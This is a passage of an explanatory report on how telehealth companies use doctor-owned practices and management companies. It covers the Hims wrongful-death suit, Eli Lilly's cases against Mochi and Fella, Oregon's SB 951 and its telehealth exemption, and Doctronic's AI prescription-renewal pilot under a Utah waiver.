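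### The suits against Hims & Hers

The drug route applies only when the product is a controlled substance. Most drugs that telehealth companies prescribe are not controlled, including bupropion, the antidepressant at issue in a wrongful-death suit against Hims & Hers Health (Hims), a publicly traded company.

Luke Tyler, a 19-year-old freshman at Washington State University, died by suicide in January 2023. His parents sued in King County Superior Court in November 2025 (SGB Law, *Family Alleges Hims & Hers Health, Inc.’s Rush Into Mental Healthcare Violated*, 2025). According to TFNL Group's *Hims*, a case summary from the family's lawyers, they allege that a Hims provider in Texas prescribed Tyler a 90-day supply of medication less than an hour after he saw an Instagram ad. The provider allegedly prescribed it without any consultation, although Tyler had disclosed a history of depression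 and self-harm, and allegedly doubled the dose 30 days later.

The parents sued Hims, its medical groups, the physicians who own those groups, the clinicians who treated Tyler, and his fraternity. Their complaint calls the medical groups "a mere alter ego" that Hims used to evade the corporate practice ban, and it alleges a civil conspiracy among Hims, the groups and the clinicians, according to *Online care is caught in the crossfire as states crack down* (Palmer, 2026), an article on the health news site STAT.

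Hims declined to discuss the litigation with STAT but said that all providers on its platform "make independent clinical decisions." *Hims & Hers Providers Can't Duck Suit Over Student's Suicide* (Adlin, 2026) reported that a judge denied summary judgment to five individual defendants in April 2026, so the claims against them can continue toward trial. The ruling concerned the providers and did not decide whether Hims is responsible for their conduct. The case was still under way in August.

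Adam Kawalek, a physician who used to work for Hims, sued in Massachusetts at about the same time. He alleges that its medical groups "did not exercise independent operational authority." A doctor who worked there may know who set the rules, which patients can rarely find out. But Kawalek has a stake in the outcome, Hims maintains that its providers are independent, and STAT reports no ruling.

### Four ways past the doctor-owned practice

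Suppose a jury awards a family $5 million for a negligent prescription, and the PC has $1 million of insurance and almost no other money. To collect the other $4 million, the family needs a legal basis for making the MSO pay, such as the Tylers' alter ego and conspiracy claims. Patients can also try vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its workers' negligence, and apparent agency, which makes a company liable if it led the patient to believe the clinician worked for it.

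| Doctrine | What the plaintiff must prove | Main obstacle in telehealth |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | A clinician was negligent while doing work for the company as its employee or agent | The clinician works for the PC, so the plaintiff must show that the MSO controlled the work |
| Apparent agency | The company presented the clinician as its own, and the patient reasonably relied on that | The website's terms may name the PC as the provider |
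| Alter ego | The companies were not truly separate, and treating them as separate would be unjust | On paper, a doctor owns the PC and the MSO owns none of it |
| Civil conspiracy | Two or more parties agreed to do something unlawful, or to use unlawful means, and caused harm | A management contract is an agreement, but usually a lawful one |

Under both vicarious liability and apparent agency, the patient has to prove ordinary malpractice, meaning that the clinician fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. The patient does not have to prove that the company itself was careless. Details differ among states.

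Apparent agency seems to fit telehealth best because the evidence is on the company's own website. Courts have long used it against hospitals whose emergency doctors were contractors. Telehealth companies likewise operate publicly under a single brand, and Palmer found that the PC's name often appears deep in the terms or the privacy policy. Christopher Robertson, a health law professor at Boston University, told STAT that patients sometimes "barely get a sense that they're working with a doctor at all."

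Alter ego claims require much more investigation because courts look for signs such as shared bank accounts, the same people in charge of both companies, or a company with too little money to meet its foreseeable debts. In Washington, where the Tylers sued, courts also ask whether someone deliberately used the corporate form to evade a duty. Contract terms like those California alleged at Carbon Health would help a plaintiff prove an alter ego claim.

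Conspiracy is even harder to prove, because Washington requires clear, cogent and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims. It is also hard to reconcile with alter ego, since Hims and its medical groups can hardly have conspired with each other if they are really one company. Plaintiffs may argue both in the alternative, but they will eventually need the facts to favor one of them.

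### Doctors who own practices in every state

An alter ego claim is more plausible if the PC's owner does very little. The owners of telehealth practices are often "51ers," physicians licensed in every state and Washington, D.C. Palmer (2025), in *Fueling telehealth’s rise, more doctors are licensed in all 50 states*, counted nine physicians with active licenses in all 50 states in 2016 and 172 in 2024. Another 356 had at least 45 licenses.

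One dermatologist told STAT that she had spent about $180,000 on 54 medical licenses, including three for US territories. Such licenses also bring in work that may have little to do with a doctor's specialty. A job listing for the owner of a telehealth medical group offered $2,000 to $3,000 a month for less than five hours of work, or at least $400 an hour. If that practice covered all 50 states and Washington, D.C., the owner would have less than six minutes a month for each. Lisa Czanko, a physician who has owned such groups, said companies sometimes just need "to plug someone into that position."

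One physician can own the medical groups that serve many telehealth brands, including competing ones. Jonah Mink owns the medical groups of Beluga Health, whose clinicians have prescribed compounded weight-loss drugs for dozens of telehealth startups. Pharmacies mix compounded drugs themselves, without the federal review that approved drugs receive. Until 2025 Mink also owned the practice behind 9amHealth, one of three telehealth companies that Eli Lilly's website refers patients to for its approved drugs. Aguilar (2026) found in *Many telehealth companies warned by FDA share clinical DNA* that at least 30 percent of the telehealth companies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned over their marketing had ties to four medical groups.

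Other owners are relatives of company leaders. A co-founder's father owns the practices affiliated with Thirty Madison, and the chief executives' fathers own those affiliated with Mochi Health and OpenLoop. These family ties make it harder to assume that the owners are independent, though they don't prove that the owners obey the companies.

An anonymous physician owner told STAT that some owners are "completely hands off" and only help with filings and yearly reports. Lawyers for telehealth companies replied that owners rarely give up all clinical leadership and that many take oversight very seriously. Kyle Zebley, who leads the industry's lobbying group, said a management contract does not mean the MSO controls clinical decisions.

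Both descriptions can be true of different owners, and nobody has published a count of how many fit each. The industry's claim is also fairly modest, since an owner can retain some leadership and still review very little care. 9amHealth is a better example than the five-hour job. It chose an endocrinologist, whose training suits a diabetes and weight-loss clinic, but she owes her position as owner partly to the company's support, which included help getting the licenses.

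Regulators could learn more by asking how many charts an owner reviewed, which protocols the owner rejected, and whether the owner ever prevailed in a disagreement with the MSO. So far, such questions have mostly come up in lawsuits. Oregon's 2025 law on management companies might have prompted them earlier, but it exempts telehealth.

### Can a competitor enforce the ban?

Eli Lilly sells Mounjaro and Zepbound, the approved injectable forms of tirzepatide. In 2025 it sued Mochi Health and Fella Health, two telehealth companies whose affiliated doctors prescribed compounded versions. Lilly argued that the companies, not the doctors, were making medical decisions. Its interest is commercial, but unlike most patients, a drugmaker can afford to investigate a competitor's prescribing practices.

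The allegations against Mochi show what corporate control might look like at scale. According to a 2025 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Eli Lilly and Company v. Mochi Health Corp*, Lilly alleged that Mochi changed every customer's dosage after December 2024 without consulting the patients or getting a clinical reason from a physician, then changed the dosages back in March 2025. The drugs also began to include additives such as niacinamide, a form of vitamin B3. Mochi told customers that the additives were "not clinically significant" and depended on which pharmacy filled the prescription. Neither statement does much to show that a doctor chose the formula.

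According to the National Law Review, the Mochi complaint also alleges that neither of the company's two owners is a licensed physician. Myra Ahmad, Mochi's chief executive, told STAT in 2025 that its providers keep their clinical autonomy. Lilly alleged that Fella's founder, who is not a physician, offered to help customers get larger doses if they contacted him or his sales staff, and that Fella too had changed prescriptions in bulk. Fella did not respond to STAT's request for comment.

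California's unfair competition law lets a private party sue over a business practice that violates some other law, but only if that party lost money or property. The corporate practice ban can be that other law. Lilly had to show how a breach of a rule meant to protect patients had injured a drug company.

In October 2025 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed Lilly's first complaint against Mochi because Lilly had alleged only damage to its reputation and had almost no facts to support it. The main example was an online complaint from one customer with a rash. Lilly then alleged that Mochi had used the doctors it hired, the treatment protocols it developed and the training it gave medical staff to steer patients toward compounded drugs, diverting sales from Lilly. In April 2026 Corley let the revised corporate practice claim proceed, according to Tushnet's *compounding pharmacies lose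 a round with Lilly on personalized medicine* (2026).

A few weeks earlier, Judge Haywood Gilliam of the same district had ruled the other way in the Fella case. He allowed Lilly's false advertising claims but rejected its corporate practice claim because Lilly had not explained how Fella's alleged lack of authority to practice medicine "in itself causes it any injury" (Tushnet, 2026, *drug makers face rocky road in making claims against sellers*).

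The rulings suggest that a competitor can enforce California's ban if it ties its lost sales to the company's control over doctors. This conclusion is tentative because both are trial court decisions about what Lilly alleged, neither binds other judges, and the bulk prescription changes alleged against Fella look much like those alleged against Mochi.

Two other courts accepted a defense central to the two-company model, that the physician's decision to prescribe, rather than the advertising, was the legal cause of any lost sale. Judges in California and Ohio ruled this way in false advertising cases that Lilly brought against Willow Health and Novo Nordisk brought against Amble Health. On this view, the doctor's independence protects the company from liability for its own marketing.

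Corley disagreed in the Mochi case, partly because Lilly had alleged direct interference with prescriptions. Tushnet, a law professor, also doubts the defense, pointing out that these services contract with doctors to prescribe exactly what the services offer. Her objection is persuasive. The main question in dispute is whether the doctor decides freely, and a court should at least let the plaintiff look for evidence before assuming the answer.

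Mochi's next motion attacked only Lilly's conspiracy claims. Mealey's *Calif. Federal Judge Trims Lilly's Conspiracy Claims In Compounded Tirzepatide Suit* (2026) reports that in September the court let Lilly pursue a conspiracy claim against a pharmacy under California's unfair competition law, but not under the federal false advertising statute. Novo Nordisk separately sued Mochi in August 2025, according to Law360's *Novo Nordisk A/S et al v. Mochi Health Corp. et al* (2025). In June 2026, STAT described the two drugmakers' four suits against Mochi and Fella as ongoing.

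### How much harm must come first

The executives who designed Done's business went to prison under drug-distribution law. In principle, prosecutors can act as soon as someone knowingly arranges an invalid prescription, before any patient is injured. But they had to prove what the executives knew, and much of their evidence was warnings the executives had ignored while prescribing continued. The sentences came about six years after the company launched, when more than 37 million pills had already been prescribed.

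A malpractice or wrongful-death suit requires an injured patient. The plaintiff can most easily hold the clinician and the PC liable, and can hold the MSO liable only if one of the four doctrines applies. This is the only one of these routes designed mainly to compensate the patient. Lilly's claim requires a competitor with lost sales rather than an injured patient, and a victory would chiefly protect Lilly. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law can obtain court orders and the return of money they are owed, but not damages.

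Consumer protection law applies to the company directly, whoever owns the PC. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, Utah and California sued Hims, alleging that it charged customers for subscriptions they had not authorized and shared their health data with advertisers without consent. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026) says a promised "free consult" drew people into the subscriptions. Hims has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Him & Hers Seeks Dismissal of FTC Lawsuit Alleging Deceptive Practices*. A regulator can sue over a misleading checkout page before anyone has taken a pill, but a company could fix its billing and privacy practices and still offer careless treatment.

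Only the corporate practice ban lets a state challenge the MSO's control before a patient is harmed, as California did with Carbon Health. Where no regulator enforces the ban, a patient who receives a careless prescription but is not seriously injured can do little except complain to a medical board. The board can discipline the clinician who signed the prescription, and perhaps the doctor who owns the PC, but not the company that wrote the pay plan.

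## Oregon's law on management companies and its telehealth exemption

In June 2025, a year before California sued Carbon Health, Oregon passed a law against many of the same contract terms. Senate Bill 951 (SB 951) lists the decisions an MSO may not take over from a medical practice and limits when the MSO can replace the practice's owner. Telehealth companies obtained an exemption, but it is much narrower than is usually described.

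In 1947, Oregon's supreme court barred corporations from owning medical practices or employing physicians. Later statutes required doctors to own most of the shares in a professional corporation (PC). State Representative Ben Bowman, who drafted SB 951, said that some owners of friendly PCs had never visited their clinics and often lived outside Oregon, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). An earlier version of his bill failed on a technicality in 2024.

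### What an MSO may not own or decide

The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3410* (2025) amended SB 951 within weeks of its passage. Under the amended text, an MSO and its shareholders, directors, employees and contractors may not together own a majority of a practice the MSO manages. Three doctors on the MSO's payroll who each own 20 percent of the practice would therefore exceed the limit. The MSO and these individuals also may not vote the practice's shares for someone else, issue its shares, pay its dividends, or buy or finance a majority stake.

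The original law also barred people from taking an MSO's pay to manage a practice it served, but the amendment deleted this ban on dual roles. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) still describes strict conditions for a doctor who is a director or officer of both companies, such as owning less than 25 percent of the practice and taking no pay for the MSO position. In the amended text, however, a doctor who meets those conditions is exempt from all of the law's limits on MSOs. A doctor who doesn't meet them can still hold both positions but must obey the limits.

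The most important provision forbids an MSO to exercise "de facto control" over a practice in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Such control includes having the final say over:

- hiring, firing, scheduling and paying clinicians;
- clinical staffing levels and the time a clinician may spend with a patient;
- diagnostic codes;
- clinical standards and policies;
- billing and collection policies;
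- the prices the practice charges;
- contracts with insurers and other outside parties;
- advertising the practice under the name of a company that is not a medical practice.

An MSO may still advise and help with all of these. Carbon Health's "complete authority" over hiring and pay would easily fail this test. An MSO with less overt control could argue that a plaintiff must also prove an effect on care, since the definition mentions one.

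SB 951 also restricts share-transfer agreements. It allows them for events such as an owner's death, disability, loss of license or indictment for fraud, or a breach of the management contract, so an MSO can no longer use them to remove an owner at will. As introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025) would also have allowed a transfer when the management contract ended, which was one of the triggers at Carbon Health, but the final text omits that provision.

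Breach is still a weak point. An MSO could write demanding payment terms into its contract and wait for the practice to miss one.

### Who can enforce it, and when

The law voids any contract term that authorizes conduct it forbids. According to the codified text in Counsel Stack's *§ 676.555*, a clinician or practice that loses money or property because of a violation can sue the MSO that manages the practice. A court can award damages, including punitive damages, and order the MSO to stop the violation, but the law gives patients no right to sue.

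The bill as introduced treated violations as unlawful trade practices. The legislature removed that penalty and allowed private lawsuits instead, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *SB 951* (2025). Elliott and colleagues still list the state's attorney general as an enforcer, but the law's section on MSOs gives that office no such role. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on doctors willing to sue the company that runs their business.

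The limits on MSOs took effect in January 2026 for companies formed in Oregon since June 9, 2025. Older companies have until January 2029 to comply. The law also exempts MSOs that serve hospitals, nursing homes, certified behavioral health providers and several other kinds of organization, as well as practices that own most of their own MSO.

### What research on corporate ownership shows

*The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that insurers, private equity firms and other corporations outside the hospital industry owned 30.1 percent of physician practices, slightly more than hospitals did. Its evidence on the effects of corporate ownership comes from studies of private equity.

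The evidence is strongest on price. Besides the increases that California's attorney general cites, Rooke-Ley and colleagues describe a study in which gastroenterology practices' prices per claim rose 28.4 percent after private equity acquisitions, mainly because professional fees rose 78.1 percent. Private equity firms often buy several practices in one area and use their combined size to bargain with insurers. In many places, practices backed by private equity have more than 30 percent of the market, and in some they have more than half. A large group owned by doctors might bargain just as hard, so these figures don't isolate the effect of taking control away from doctors. SB 951 also doesn't limit a group's size.

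Fuse Brown reports that more doctors leave after private equity buys their practice. Doctors at practices run by Optum have described pressure to see more patients, though such accounts can't establish how common this pressure is.

Findings on patient outcomes are mixed. Studies have found more hospital-acquired infections and other adverse events after private equity acquisitions, but some studies of fertility clinics found better results. A Texas case offers more direct evidence about control. A jury found that an MSO backed by private equity and its affiliated medical group had pressed hospital doctors to put the MSO's finances above patient care, and awarded $10 million. An appeals court reduced the damages but upheld the finding that the companies had violated the state's corporate practice ban.

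Little of this applies to telehealth. Patients can't catch a hospital infection from an online visit, and a company that charges them a monthly subscription gains little from bargaining power over local insurers. The pressure to see patients quickly does carry over, as the Done Global case showed. AI could reduce that pressure, because a company that uses little of its doctors' time has less reason to hurry them. But the company would still earn more by prescribing more, and the price and infection studies can't show how often an AI service would act on that incentive.

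### How telehealth companies got their exemption

The American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm, ATA Action, opposed the bill. Its head, Kyle Zebley, told Oregon lawmakers that no investor would be comfortable with a law that "allows no input into medical leadership," Palmer reports. ATA Action argued that investors need to know a medical group will have stable leaders and stay solvent. It warned that without that assurance, telehealth companies would leave Oregon and fewer new ones would start there, so patients would lose access to care.

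The concern about stability is reasonable, but SB 951 already lets an MSO plan for an owner's death or loss of license. Wanting a say in who leads the doctors is harder to defend, because the ban is meant to keep that power from investors. The warning that patients would lose access is plausible, especially for those who rely on online addiction treatment, but Palmer reports no evidence of how many companies would have left.

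Bowman met more than a dozen times with telehealth companies, including Hims, Amazon and Teladoc. He complained that the industry kept asking for "blanket exemptions to everything." He said he granted an exemption because telehealth was new enough to need a separate discussion, and denied that it deserved less scrutiny.

The bill as introduced already exempted telemedicine companies with no physical presence in Oregon. The final version also covers proxy voting and allows a company to have a location there if it needs one to follow federal rules on prescribing controlled drugs.

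Oregon's telehealth exemption lifts only two of the law's seven prohibitions, the ones on majority ownership and proxy voting. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 951 A Staff Measure Summary* lists telemedicine providers as exempt without noting this limit, and Palmer also writes that Oregon exempted telehealth businesses. Another Oregon law still requires doctors to hold most of a PC's voting shares, so investors can't buy the practice outright. The exemption mainly benefits a friendly PC whose owner works for the MSO.

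The rest of the law still applies to telehealth, including the ban on de facto control. That ban could cause problems for companies that advertise under a single national brand, if the MSO has the final say over advertising a practice under that name. The ban on *acquiring* a majority of the shares also remains, so it is unclear how an MSO's employee could lawfully obtain the stake that the exemption allows them to own.

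The law exempts an "entity that is engaged in the practice of telemedicine," but MSOs usually say they don't practice medicine. A court would probably extend the exemption to MSOs that serve telemedicine practices, since it would otherwise have almost no effect.

Telehealth companies won similar concessions elsewhere. Vermont's bill would have required owners to have "meaningful ownership" of their practices and to be physically present in the state. ATA Action objected that this would disrupt the two-company model, and lawmakers added an exemption. The bill was still pending in early June 2026, and DLA Piper reports that Vermont tightened its rules in July. Washington's bill also gained an exemption but failed to advance in 2026.

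### The first test: PeaceHealth and ApolloMD

The first lawsuit under SB 951 concerned emergency rooms. PeaceHealth, a nonprofit hospital system, had relied on a local group, Eugene Emergency Physicians, for about 35 years. In February 2026 it announced that ApolloMD, a Georgia-based MSO, would replace the group. A new company, Lane Emergency Physicians, would hold the staffing contract. Its sole owner was Johne Chapman, an Illinois-based doctor who, according to application materials discussed in court, had worked for ApolloMD since 2023.

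All 41 of the local group's clinicians refused to reapply for jobs at the new company, according to *How the PeaceHealth physician dispute became a national test for corporate medicine* (Becker's ASC Review). The group sued in March, alleging that ApolloMD recruited the new company's doctors under its own name, dictated their pay and staffing levels, and negotiated contracts for the company. ApolloMD replied that a physician owned the new company, which made the clinical decisions, while ApolloMD handled billing, recruiting and data analysis (*ED physicians sue to block PeaceHealth-ApolloMD contract*, Becker's Hospital Review).

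Federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of testimony and argument over four days. A PeaceHealth executive testified that ApolloMD had a "playbook," which Kasubhai took as a sign of who was directing the doctors. Witnesses also revealed that ApolloMD and Lane Emergency Physicians had no written contract. Kasubhai called their arrangement "a handshake and a wink," according to *Federal judge in Eugene says ApolloMD officials were dishonest under oath* (Eckert, 2026). He thought ApolloMD had created the practice to control liability for itself and PeaceHealth rather than to manage services.

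Kasubhai also said that Chapman and ApolloMD's chief executive, Yogin Patel, had tried to deceive the court, though he did not pursue perjury or contempt at the time. Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) quoted him as saying that "there are ways to perform as an MSO in Oregon" but that "they didn't do that."

On May 6, before the judge ruled on the request to block the plan, PeaceHealth agreed to keep the local doctors. The parties signed a three-year contract two weeks later and ended the case with a *Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, which prevents the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again.

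Bowman said the law had worked. It let the doctors question ApolloMD's leaders under oath, and Kasubhai said the testimony had laid the foundation for the deal. But Governor Tina Kotek had also urged PeaceHealth to reverse course, more than 6,800 people had signed a petition, and the hospitals faced losing their emergency doctors. *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan, signals a reunion* (Eckert, 2026) quotes the Oregon Nurses Association crediting the combined pressure.

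Kasubhai insisted that his oral findings were "real and concrete," but they don't bind other courts. The settlement also left some possible defenses undecided:

- SB 951 defines an MSO as a company that provides management services under a *written* agreement. ApolloMD had none with the new practice, so it could have argued that it wasn't an MSO.
- The right to sue belongs to clinicians and practices that have a management contract with the MSO. Eugene Emergency Physicians was ApolloMD's competitor and had no such contract.
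- MSOs that existed before June 2025 have until 2029 to comply. Lane Emergency Physicians was new, but ApolloMD was not.

The lack of a contract is the weakest of these defenses. Kasubhai thought it had helped ApolloMD hide its control, and a court would be reluctant to let a company escape the law by putting nothing in writing. The other two defenses are stronger, but the legislature could remove both with small amendments.

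### Would an AI service be covered?

The exemption uses another statute's definition of telemedicine, which the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3727* (2025) reproduces. Telemedicine is medical care "by a physician or physician associate from a distance using electronic communications." The doctor and patient need not be online at the same time. Whether the exemption covers an AI service therefore depends on what licensed people still do in providing the care. The table assumes an online service with no clinic in Oregon.

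| Who makes the clinical decisions | Is the service exempt as telemedicine? | Do SB 951's other limits on MSOs apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts them and a physician reviews every case | Probably | Yes |
| AI makes them and a physician checks a sample | Doubtful | Yes |
| AI makes them under a practice made up only of nurse practitioners | No | Perhaps not |
| AI makes them and no medical practice is involved | No | No |

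A service whose physicians review every case probably qualifies even if each review takes 20 seconds, because the definition sets no minimum effort. A service whose physicians review only a sample is harder to classify. Suppose AI treats 10,000 patients and physicians check 200 of the cases. The company could argue that those 200 mean it is "engaged in" telemedicine. But the other 9,800 patients received no care from a physician, and a court should refuse to exempt a business that treats most of its patients this way.

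SB 951 may also leave a gap for services that rely on nurse practitioners. The definition of telemedicine doesn't include nurse practitioners, so these services can't use the telehealth exemption. They may not need it, since Elliott and colleagues note that some lawyers think the law doesn't apply to practices with no physicians or physician associates. An AI company could therefore have a reason to choose a nurse practitioner as its friendly owner.

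SB 951 would not apply to an AI company that operates without a medical practice, but Oregon's ban on unlicensed practice would. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes, Chapter 677* (2025), a person practices medicine by offering to diagnose or treat illness "by any means, methods, devices or instrumentalities." A diagnosis counts even if it relies only on information the patient supplied. The chapter excludes the sale or hire of lawful devices, and an AI company would surely argue that its software is a lawful device. That exclusion fits a blood pressure cuff better than a service that offers diagnoses to its users.

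SB 951's rule on clinical standards is the most useful one that still applies to the exempt service. If the MSO supplies the AI and the practice can't change the AI's treatment rules or switch it off, the MSO arguably has the final say over clinical standards, which the law forbids. But only the practice or its clinicians could sue the MSO under SB 951, and the telehealth exemption lets one of the MSO's own employees own the practice.

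## Doctronic: an AI company with doctor-owned affiliates and a state waiver

Doctronic, which has run a medical chatbot since 2023, already offers the kind of service that Oregon's law fits poorly. Patients can talk to its AI for free or see a doctor from an affiliated practice by video for $39, and in Utah they can have the AI renew their prescriptions. Utah allows the renewals under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that temporarily relaxes specific rules for an AI company that meets set conditions.

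### One brand, three legal positions

Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* cover the AI tool, the video visits and the Utah renewals in separate articles, and the company accepts a different degree of responsibility for each.

| | Free AI tool | Video visits | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the service | Doctronic | A doctor at an affiliated practice | Doctronic's AI, under an affiliated doctor's name |
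| Is it the practice of medicine, in Doctronic's view? | No | Yes, by the doctor | Yes, by the named doctor |
| What Doctronic disclaims | Accuracy, and all liability for the output | Control over the doctor's care | Very little, since the AI tool's disclaimers don't apply |
| Cap on Doctronic's own liability | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The limits of the relevant insurance | The limits of the relevant insurance |
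| Whom an injured patient could sue | Doctronic | The doctor and the practice | The named doctor, the practice and Doctronic |

Users of the free tool have the least protection. Doctronic tells them that the tool is not a physician and that they should promptly check its answers with one. Someone who followed a wrong answer and ended up in the hospital could accuse the company of negligence, but would face the disclaimer and then the $200 cap on liability. Doctronic concedes that the law forbids some such limits, and a judge or arbitrator might well refuse to apply the cap to a serious injury.

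The company described its technology differently when it applied to Utah. Its proposal is part of the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title. The proposal cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of 500 urgent-care visits whose authors include Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and the physician Adam Oskowitz. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Under a function-based rule, the study would help a regulator argue that the tool does what only doctors may do, although a company may test how well its software diagnoses people and still tell users not to treat the answers as a diagnosis.

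The video visits follow the ordinary two-company model. Seven affiliated professional companies provide the care, and five of them have "Doctronic Physicians Group" in their names. Doctronic supplies the platform and administrative support. It says it does not control the doctors, but acknowledges that it and the practices may have a financial interest in one another. The shared name would help a patient who argued apparent agency. But Doctronic identifies the practices near the top of its terms, while some telehealth companies put this information where it is hard to find.

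Doctors on these visits may use the free tool's output when they make a diagnosis. Doctronic accepts no responsibility for that output when a patient relies on it, but a doctor who relies on it is responsible for the result.

Patients using any of the services agree to take disputes with Doctronic to private arbitration and to give up class actions, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days. Small claims can still go to court. The clause covers disputes between users and the company and does not mention the doctors, so a patient might have to arbitrate against Doctronic while suing the doctor in court over the same prescription.

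### How the liability cap grew

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* (2024), issued when the company was called Uplift Cardio, warned that its chatbot was "frequently incorrect" and barred anyone without a primary care physician from using it. The terms excluded liability for loss of life and limited most users' claims to one dollar. Users also had to cover the company's legal costs for claims arising from their use of the service, even if they had used it properly.

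By spring 2026 the cap had risen to $200 or six months' fees, but Doctronic still stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6. It reasoned that Doctronic was now helping to issue prescriptions and exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice disclaimer and, for prescription renewals, stop denying a doctor-patient relationship and lift the $200 cap.

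Doctronic's current terms do all three. This was a gain for patients, and Utah could press for it because the state could cancel the pilot at any time.

The new cap is hard to evaluate because Doctronic does not disclose the insurance limits in its terms. If a bad renewal caused $3 million of harm and the relevant policy covered $1 million, Doctronic would owe at most $1 million, and the patient would have to seek the rest from the doctor and the practice. Doctronic still excludes punitive and indirect damages for every service. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI.

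### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 to test AI products that existing rules would block or leave in doubt. The office cannot relax those rules alone. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, the agency that regulates the industry has to join each agreement. Earlier agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*. For Doctronic, the second agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines doctors. It signed in October 2025 and agreed to relax three sets of rules:

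- **Unlicensed practice.** The division will not take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals without a license, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.
- **Telehealth standards.** The AI meets several of the rules for telehealth providers if it follows the company's own workflow. It does not have to create medical records or make them available to patients, as a telehealth provider must.
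- **Discipline of the doctor.** The division will not pursue a doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal.

Doctors are protected from discipline only if they do "not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider." A doctor whose name is used for 5,000 renewals is protected even without reviewing any of them, but may lose that protection by phoning a patient about a worrying answer. The state probably meant to keep ordinary rules in force for ordinary care, but the condition gives doctors a reason to avoid contacting patients.

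The waiver on medical records could hurt patients who want to sue. Doctronic promised to log every decision the AI makes and keep the logs available for review, but the agreement does not give patients a right to see them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned Utah that patients may struggle to get the records that would show what happened and who is responsible. The group asked for records of what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.

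Utah still lets anyone the AI harms seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, and the company must cover the two agencies' losses if someone makes a claim against them. Doctronic must have adequate "financial resources," but no clause requires it to carry insurance, which matters more now that the company's liability is capped at its insurance limits.

Doctronic's monthly reports to the AI office include how many renewals the AI approved and refused and how often doctors agreed. The company must also report complaints and any patient harm it learns about, but the agreement sets no separate deadline for reporting serious injuries. It also doesn't require Doctronic to contact patients afterward to find out whether a renewal harmed them.

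Utah can waive only its own rules, so the agreement leaves federal law in force. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and her clinic has no appointments for six weeks. Under the agreement, her request would go like this:

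1. She creates an account. Before the AI discusses her prescription, Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state.
2. An outside company verifies her identity, and she uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label.
3. The AI matches the name and the drug, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
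4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests.
5. If her answers fit its guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change her dose or start a new drug. If her case is complicated, or if she asks, a doctor licensed in Utah decides.
6. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor also reviews every approval before it goes to the pharmacy. In later phases, the approval goes there directly.
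7. The pharmacist can see that AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Doctronic charges a $4 fee, and patients the AI does not clear get a free video visit, according to Medical Economics (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reported that Doctronic does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, although the refill appears in Surescripts.

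These checks are much more thorough than those at Done Global, whose clinical president signed refills without opening a patient's records. The weak point is step 4, because much of the AI's information comes from the patient. If this woman's kidneys had started to fail without her knowing, a recent blood test in her medical record might show the problem, but the pill bottle and Surescripts would not.

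### How long doctors keep checking

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every AI decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterward |
| Three | Everyone else | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The signed agreement requires doctors to review renewals for 250 patients in total. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would have meant 2,250 renewals across the nine classes on the agreement's drug list.

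The list attached to the agreement contains 192 drugs, so the first 250 patients would average only about 1.3 per drug. It runs from vitamin E and melatonin to birth control, antidepressants and blood thinners, and it includes bupropion, the drug at issue in the wrongful-death suit against Hims. Most of the 250 patients will probably ask for a few very common medicines, so doctors could finish the first phase with good evidence about blood pressure pills and almost none about the riskier drugs.

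The agreement also lists measures of the AI's performance, such as how often doctors agree with it, but sets no passing score for any of them. In phase three, if the AI handled 10,000 renewals in a month, doctors would check 500 to 1,000 of them. The other 9,000 or more prescriptions would be in the name of a doctor who might know nothing about the patient.

### The medical board objects

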